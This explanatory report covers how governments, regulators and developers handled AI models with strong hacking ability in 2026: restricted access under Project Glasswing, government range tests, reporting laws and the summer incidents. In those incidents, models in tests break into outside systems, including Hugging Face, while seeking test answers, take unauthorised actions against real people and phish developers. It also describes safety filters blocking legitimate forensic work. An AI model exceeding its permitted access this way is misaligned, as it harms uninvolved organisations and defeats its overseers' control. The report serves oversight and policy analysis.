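# How governments and financial regulators respond to AI models that can hack, and who gets access to them

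## AI hacking ability and the question of who knows what

Since April 2026, some AI models have been good enough at finding software flaws and using them to break in that developers, banks and governments treat access to the models as a security matter. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which people also use to write, program and analyse data. On 7 April 2026, the US developer Anthropic announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release the model to everyone. Instead, about fifty selected organisations received it under a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

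The worry spread quickly beyond technology firms because software runs most critical infrastructure. This includes power, water, health care, communications, payments and other services whose failure would harm a whole society. By mid-April, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the chief executives of the largest American banks about the model (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

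Officials were now making decisions about AI hacking abilities that they mostly could not observe themselves. A developer knows what its model can do before any government does, and a software maker usually learns of a flaw before its customers do. Much of the policy since April has been meant to get this information to the people who need it without also giving it to attackers.

### The life of one flaw

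A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack. A flaw named Copy Fail, which became public on 29 April 2026, went through all the stages that can come between the two. It was in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. The kernel is the core of the system and controls what each user may do.

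*A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, traces the Copy Fail flaw to the combination of three independent changes made between 2011 and 2017. The last, an optimisation to the kernel's cryptography code, had the side effect of letting an ordinary user tamper with the copy of a trusted program held in memory and so take complete control of the machine. The attack leaves the files on disk unchanged, so an investigator might later find no trace there, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026).

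Plenty of flaws start as harmless mistakes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. The underlying error dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every human reviewer and every automated test then missed it until Mythos Preview found it in 2026. (It was a minor one. The team doubts that anyone could easily build a working attack on it.)

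Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel, existed for nine years before the security company Theori found it. On its Copy Fail website, Theori credits its researcher Taeyang Lee with the initial hunch about where an unexplored class of bugs might lie. Theori's AI tool then went through the kernel's whole cryptography section in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found. Finding flaws that quickly is a change from the slow, expensive work long done by skilled people, many of them outsiders whom software companies pay per valid report. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams who received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024.

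The next step is disclosure, which means telling the software's maker and later the public. Lee reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March 2026. On 1 April the team added a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability, to the main version of the kernel. The flaw got its number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities on 22 April, and a week later Theori published it with a working exploit.

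The fix was public for four weeks before its importance was widely known. Most organisations get Linux from a distributor such as Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each distributor has to pick up a fix, test it and ship it. A kernel maintainer said afterwards that this was one of the few flaws his team had scored for severity, and that he found it confusing that people had ignored it. But the security developer Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, counted 168 flaws that the kernel team had scored on that same Saturday, 25 April. Copy Fail's score of 7.8 out of 10 did not stand out, since the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. Solar Designer asked the kernel team to warn distributors directly in such cases, about a week, and never more than fourteen days, before publication. But the kernel team and the distributors' private mailing list have very different policies, and the security firm Qualys had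 already announced in March that it would stop coordinating with both.

Accounts differ on how ready the distributors were. Theori says it held back its exploit for a month while they prepared, and CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* also reports that the major distributions were patched before publication. But Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* lists some major distributions as still lacking an update. The mailing-list exchange fits Tenable's account better, since distributors would have found it hard to prepare for a flaw whose significance nobody had pointed out.

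A patch protects only those who install it, and many organisations install patches late or not at all. A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that in 2025 they had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's report on the study. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the list, told federal civilian agencies on 10 June 2026 to prioritise their updates by risk, according to the law-firm alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

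Attackers took less than 43 days to act. On 30 April, one day after publication, UCLA relayed reports of real attacks using Copy Fail. CISA added it to the list on 1 May and urged federal agencies to patch within two weeks. The damage seems to have been modest at that point. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft had seen only limited use, mostly by people testing the published exploit. Attackers also needed some existing access to a machine before they could use Copy Fail on it.

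Defenders could install a fix for Copy Fail as soon as it was published. They are worse off with a zero-day, a vulnerability that is unknown to the software's maker or has no fix yet. (Statistics on attacks use the word more narrowly, for a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public.) Mosk cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days, and a mean of 34, after someone had noticed the attack.

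### Why the same skill attacks and defends

Repairing a program and breaking into it both start with looking for vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues used a simple procedure to do this with Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to test them. It repeated these steps and ended with either a bug report and a demonstration or no finding. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those most likely to contain vulnerabilities, and a final copy filtered out trivial findings. A criminal's procedure would look the same until someone decided what to do with the report.

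A model that could find flaws but not exploit them would be less useful to defenders, who often learn which flaws matter by building the exploit. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. From the source code, a standard protection appeared to block any attack. Only trying to exploit the flaw showed that the protection did not cover that code, and that a stranger on the internet could take over the server.

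Patches also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Systems that haven't installed the fix are then protected only by the time it takes to turn it into an exploit. Given 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, Mythos Preview picked 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of those.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. A rule that applied only to models built for hacking would therefore not have covered it. Their explanation is plausible because every step in the procedure above is ordinary debugging: understand what the code should do, notice where it does something else, test, and try again. Training a model to fix programs can therefore also make it better at breaking them. The ability seems to have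 surprised the model's makers. A month earlier, the same team had called its previous model far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one browser test, that model produced 2 working exploits and the new one produced 181.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models, so there is evidence of the jump from outside the company. The explanation for the jump still rests mostly on Anthropic's word, because outsiders cannot inspect the training, and Anthropic stands to gain from a reputation for powerful models.

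Carlini and colleagues expect the shared skill to favour defenders in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that bombard a program with random input until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because a skilled person must still turn a fuzzer's crash into an attack, while Mythos Preview can produce the finished attack. Carlini and colleagues also allow that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

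### What a regulator cannot see

Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. For example, someone selling a used car may know that the gearbox is failing. Buyers cannot easily find out, so they offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

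Regulators, like buyers, face a problem economists call hidden information. If officials cannot tell which models can break into a bank, they cannot say which models need rules, and any threshold they set will catch harmless products or let dangerous ones through. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often keep their training data, the safety problems they found during development, and the results of internal tests to themselves. Officials can't build a comparable model to check, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Leading companies also run internal models more capable than anything they sell. Mythos Preview was such a model for a while, and Anthropic's partners were already using it in March, before the public had heard of it.

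Regulators also face a problem called hidden action, which means they cannot see whether a firm takes care. A car insurer has the same problem, because it can inspect the car but can't watch how the owner drives or whether the owner locks the doors. A bank that patches its software within a day and a bank that takes a year may both report a quarter without incidents, because most unpatched holes go unused most of the time. Regulators also can't see whether a developer that promises to guard a restricted model is doing so carefully. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's pre-release decision that a risk is acceptable, and too little incident reporting to judge how well current precautions work.

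Hidden information and hidden actions need different remedies. Testing a model helps with hidden information, but it doesn't show whether a bank installed last month's patches. To enforce patching, a regulator needs inspections, reporting duties or penalties after the fact.

Telling everyone about an unpatched vulnerability also tells attackers, whereas telling every buyer about a car's faulty gearbox hurts only the seller. When Mythos Preview launched in April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It published cryptographic hashes of some reports instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals none of its content but lets anyone confirm later that the document existed and has not changed. This lets outsiders hold Anthropic to account without helping attackers, though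 they cannot judge from a hash whether the flaw is serious.

Governments keep secrets for similar reasons. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, created the category "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber abilities pass a certain threshold. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the test for this threshold is classified, so the public doesn't know where it is set.

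The table shows what each party can know. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees individual banks, insurers or markets and can demand information from them. An approved firm is one that a developer or government has cleared to use a restricted model.

| Party | The model's abilities | Flaws it has found | Each firm's exposure | Rules for release | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Most, but only once the model exists | Those from its own searches, plus what partners share | Little beyond what partners share | Its own terms; a classified threshold only if officials share it | Misuse on its own service |
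| Government testers | What they can measure with the access they get | Those from their own tests, or that others report | Little | The classified test, for officials with clearance | What firms and other agencies pass on |
| Financial supervisors | What developers or testers share | Mostly public ones | What they ask of the firms they oversee | Published rules, plus what other agencies share | What those firms report |
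| Approved firms | What they see in use | Those in code they scan | Their own, in detail | Their own terms of access | Their own |
| Other firms | Published results | Those already public | Their own, with weaker tools | Published criteria | Their own, plus public reports |
| Software makers | Published results, unless approved | Those in their products, once someone reports them | Often who the customers are, seldom who installed the patch | Published criteria, unless approved | Attacks that customers or researchers report |
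| The public | Published results | Those already public | Almost nothing | Published text only | What others choose or have to publish |

The column on exposure is the weak one because knowing that a particular flaw endangers a particular bank requires combining knowledge of the flaw, which the developer or software maker may have, with knowledge of the state of the bank's systems, which the bank has. A supervisor can demand information about the bank's systems, but it can hardly ask about a flaw it has never heard of. The public record is good on when a maker issued a fix, but it doesn't show whether users installed it, as Mosk notes.

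### Main events, April to December 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026).
- **By 13 April:** The US Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve chair warn bank chief executives about the model.
- **16 April:** News agencies report that the Bank of England is testing AI risks to the financial system.
- **29 April:** Theori publishes Copy Fail.
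- **1 May:** CISA adds Copy Fail to its list of exploited vulnerabilities.
- **19 May:** IBM announces that it has joined Project Glasswing.
- **2 June:** President Trump issues Executive Order 14409.
- **2 June:** Anthropic extends access to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
- **10 June:** CISA directs federal civilian agencies to prioritise security updates by risk.
- **12 June:** The US government issues an export order affecting access to AI models.
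- **6 October:** Anthropic opens three tiers of access for security professionals.
- **Early December:** US officials urge a faster move to new encryption.

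## How governments learn what a model can do

Government testers examine a new model more closely than anyone else outside its developer. Other officials depend on what the developer publishes, what the law requires it to report, or what investigators can force it to hand over.

### Government testing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models and publish some of the results. AISI answers to the Cabinet Office, and CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce. They get early access through agreements with developers. CAISI signed its first two in August 2024, under an earlier name, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release.

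The timing of an assessment matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and nobody can withdraw them after release. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it planned to release the parameters by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, which left four days to act on it before that deadline (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

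Testers of closed models ask for more access than the public gets. For cyber tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) switches off the developer's filters against hacking requests. These filters are part of a model's safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that make it refuse or flag harmful requests. Until the summer of 2026, AISI also routinely gave the models open access to the internet. The aim, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, is to find the most a model can do. With the filters on, testers would partly be measuring the filters, and would learn little about what a user who got around them could achieve. The scores therefore don't describe the product the public uses.

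The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute also builds simulated networks called ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

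Those figures could overstate or understate how well the model would do in a real attack. The range had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was an easier target than many real networks. But the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), and the model was still making progress at the cap. An attacker with more money could have kept going. Mythos Preview failed a second range in April, called Cooling Tower, which imitates a site with industrial control equipment. That failure is weak evidence about power stations, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

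Mythos Preview also led in CAISI's figures. One of CAISI's tests is ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which models try to build working exploits for known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the best public model at the time scored 40.7.

Test results go out of date quickly. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The model's name had not changed, so an official relying on the April figures would have underestimated the newer version.

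A report can be out of date on the day it appears. On 30 March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 per attempt, but none finished it. This was accurate for public models, but Anthropic's partners already had access to Mythos Preview.

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network follows many recommended security practices, and its builders did not deliberately add a way in. Two OpenAI models still broke through in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

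GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

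A setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones, but it lacked the active monitoring and real-time response that AISI had said in April it would build into later ranges. The test can't show whether a bank's own security team would notice such an attack in time, which is what a bank would most want to know.

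AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, and published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. The testers therefore knew before the launch what the model could do to a hardened network, while most banks found out afterwards. The published Zero Energy results so far cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test other developers' models too.

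### Developers' own ratings

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card that describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. Some developers also rate the model's risk on their own scale. OpenAI's scale for cyber ability has a "High" level and, above it, a "Critical" level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

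OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out Critical, which is weaker than saying the model had reached it. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical at launch. AISI said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

The security company Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models, got a less clear-cut result than AISI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on average in simulated network attacks, but the company saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI had seen the same model beat a hardened network in all 11 completed runs.

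Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular also tested the model on evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed, which a range without defenders barely tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had improved a lot at breaking in but hardly at all at staying hidden, and a regulator who saw only that it had reached "Critical", the top of OpenAI's scale, would miss this.

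Ratings describe a model's ability, but to judge the risk from a public model, officials also need to know how well its safeguards work. Most figures on safeguards come from the developer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. Outsiders would need the same test set to check OpenAI's figure, and attackers may try tricks that are not in it.

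Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some of the alarming announcements have a commercial motive, since developers have enormous costs to fund and a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. This possibility is a good reason to want outside tests. But AISI's results have so far supported developers' claims about what their models can do, so exaggeration doesn't look like the main problem with system cards.

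A bigger problem is that developers write system cards for models they are about to release, not for those they keep internal. One unreleased model took part in the most serious incident of the summer, and OpenAI (2026) later described it as "an internal-only research prototype". Officials reading system cards would not have known it existed.

### What the law makes developers report

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, including cyber attacks.

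Developers that sign the code send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they put it on the European market. The report describes the tests, their results and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Developers publish a summary at most, and only if publishing it helps people assess or reduce the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act.

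California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes more information public. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, whereas most other duties begin when a model is released. The public does not see these summaries.

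New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report an incident. It puts the new oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The same department would receive reports about AI incidents and about banks' security, which could help bring together knowledge of models and knowledge of banks' systems.

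| | Status in December 2026 | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force, with fines since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious breach of the model's security, up to 15 for other harm | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk |
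| California SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frameworks and model reports; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Frameworks and model reports |

The state laws may not last in this form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

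The deadlines apply only to incidents that meet a narrow legal definition. In California, an incident counts if it involves death or injury, or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of such a catastrophe. An intrusion that disrupts a company for two weeks would normally not qualify.

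### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand documents and testimony from AI companies under its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

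Unlike the other channels, this gives officials access to internal records that a developer did not write for them. But investigators have to know what to ask for, and they usually arrive after the event. The law also exempts what companies hand over from public records requests, so banks and software makers would learn little unless the FTC brought a case. The investigation is also limited to consumer protection, roughly whether a company misled or mistreated its customers. A developer could describe its safeguards honestly and still have a model that can break into a power company.

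Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

### The incidents of summer 2026

From 9 to 13 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026), OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the models went outside the test to look for the answers.

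Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI linked suspicious activity on its own network to its tests and began to cancel the passwords and keys that its models had obtained. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some too. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because the intruder had used them. OpenAI realised only then that the intruder was its own agent. Willison reconstructed this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August.

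OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, makes the company look better. It says OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but the company learned from the victim that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The statement also left out which data the models had reached and how long their access had lasted, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The two companies' accounts of how the intruder got in did not match either. A week later, OpenAI said its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests.

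When Hugging Face investigated, its team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' filters misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The team switched to an open-weight model running on its own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access to models without those restrictions.

Other cases soon followed. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the same partner had built the test, and a setup error had connected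 the model to the internet although its instructions said it was offline.

AISI's own test went wrong in the same weeks. Between 25 and 28 July, models it was testing took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A human reviewer stopped the most serious attempt, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself, so the institute noticed the problem only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within an hour and briefed the NCSC and other authorities the same day, according to Out-Law.

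On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website during a test by Irregular, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By 6 August, Meta had also said that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found out, and when | Whom they told | Public disclosure |
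|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its models' role on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement; OpenAI told the maker of the flawed software and began notifying other services | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | The NCSC and other authorities on 28 July; the code-hosting site GitHub before publication | 4 August |
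| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | July | Irregular | OpenAI | 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Before 30 July | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts | All affected parties | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | The affected party | By 9 September |

The biggest case is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, although Out-Law notes that some commentators suspected one. The victim went public and reported a crime before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. A stunt would also make little sense for AISI, which had to admit that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

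The official channels did little to bring these cases to light. AISI was the only government body to find a problem itself, and it did so in a test it was running. The Hugging Face intrusion probably fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The models arguably deceived their developer, but the law would also require a clear rise in catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which might include an intrusion like this one. But the Commission could not yet impose fines in July, and one of the models was a prototype that OpenAI never put on the market. These reporting duties apply to developers, so they do not cover a government tester like AISI.

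It is also unclear whether anyone told the police about AISI's case, although the actions involved may have broken Britain's computer misuse law. The Cabinet Office did not immediately say whether anyone had, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that headlines about models "going rogue" draw attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They also think regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. The table supports the second point, since every incident in it happened in testing, where the public had no access and release rules had no effect.

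The testers have since tightened their procedures. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it said it was adding monitoring that can block a model during a test. It also began reviewing about 40,000 older test runs. OpenAI says that it monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, and that a model must pass a safety check before staff may use it internally. Tighter limits may make the results harder to interpret. AISI had allowed internet access to imitate a capable human attacker, and a model that fails on a closed network might have succeeded on an open one.

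### The case for compulsory reporting

Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was among those who called on OpenAI to share far more about the Hugging Face intrusion so that others could learn from it, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The wider argument for a legal duty to disclose is that the public record of that summer depends so much on luck and goodwill. Hugging Face noticed an intruder and chose to publish, and if it had cleaned up quietly, OpenAI would have found it harder to connect the two investigations. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because the company was collecting transcripts for an outside reviewer. Within about three weeks of the first case becoming public, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Meta all had something to disclose,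 so there may well be older cases that nobody has looked for.

Developers have a good security reason not to publish some details. On 21 July OpenAI did not name the software in which its models had found a zero-day, because the maker was still working on a patch. It named the product a week later. Developers can still report such details to an official body in confidence, and California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. But a state emergency office that holds details of unpatched flaws is itself an attractive target for hackers.

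Early reports are likely to be wrong. The first accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face disagreed, and Anthropic's first search missed a case. The EU code's approach, a short first report followed by updates, deals with this fairly well.

The worry about liability is harder to answer. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts after finding its fourth incident, although the definitions above did not clearly require it to. A few months later, the FTC was demanding documents about safety incidents from the companies that had disclosed them. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to search less thoroughly, and a duty to report only known incidents would strengthen that incentive. Lawmakers could weaken it by treating prompt reports leniently or by requiring developers to search their test records. They would also need a lower reporting threshold than California's, or the duty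 would miss most cases like those in July.

For now, the companies have turned to private reviewers. Anthropic says its agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs for an initial eight weeks, gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and AISI said it also intended to use METR. Letting an outside reviewer see confidential material without publishing it addresses much of the objection about secrecy. But the organisation under review chooses the reviewer and agrees the terms, and METR, a small nonprofit, would be checking two rival developers and the government body that tests them both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a law that would place evaluators inside the labs.

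## How developers choose who may use a restricted model

Restricted access means a developer releases a model only to organisations that it or a government has approved. Developers often call these organisations trusted partners. In April 2026, Anthropic itself picked the first partners for Mythos Preview, while talking to US officials about what the model could do. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran programmes that outsiders could apply to, and the US government was helping to review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access.

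### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven partners on 7 April. Four were the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services, and three were the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, and JPMorganChase. Nearly all of them make software or equipment that many other organisations depend on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

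JPMorganChase was the only bank among the eleven named organizations. Any other bank with access was either in the unnamed group or joined later, so its customers and competitors would learn of its access only if the bank disclosed it or the press reported it.

Anthropic expected the partners' search for flaws to include penetration testing (simulating an attack to find ways in) and testing compiled programs without their source code. The launch announcement did not describe how Anthropic would monitor the partners.

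Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for partners. An even split among about fifty organisations would give each $2 million, but Anthropic did not say how it would divide the credits. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that rate, reading 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set for each attempt at its simulated company, would cost $2,500. Partners were to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

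On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic explained its choices a little more this time. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access.

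The announcement left out those requirements, the names of the new members, how Anthropic had ranked the candidates and whom it had turned down. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A water company that serves one city would struggle to qualify under a yardstick of 100 million people, but the maker of control software used by hundreds of water companies might qualify easily.

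In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie had already objected that Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which critical infrastructure to defend first. They argued that its staff and expertise are limited, so it will miss things, and that the people who then lose their hospital or electricity "never had a say".

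Schneier and Lie accept that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly and that it was sensible to start with the largest software makers. Anthropic also had few good alternatives in April, since a general release would have armed attackers and withholding the model entirely would have left the flaws in place. Anthropic more or less conceded the objection when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to the work, but eight months later it still decides most applications alone.

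The choice of partners also affects competition. Rivals of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could not use the model unless they were in the programme too. Axios points out that selective access benefits developers commercially, because they can sell their most powerful models while keeping the hacking abilities from the general public.

### The case for arming defenders first

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described a plan much like Glasswing in May 2025. Their general strategy, which they called "differential access", was to shape who can use AI hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. One version was a small coalition of "keystone defenders" that would use AI to test and patch widely used software. Their examples included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all of which became Glasswing partners.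 In *Beyond Glasswing* (2026), Ee and Kraprayoon compare the idea with what happened.

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, so a developer that withholds a model from everyone also withholds it from the people who would fix them.

Attackers will also get similar models before long, whatever one developer does. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models usually lag the frontier by about eight months. A hostile state could also build its own model, or copy one by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of a better one). In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's Astra models, which broke through AISI's hardest range, arrived sooner than that.

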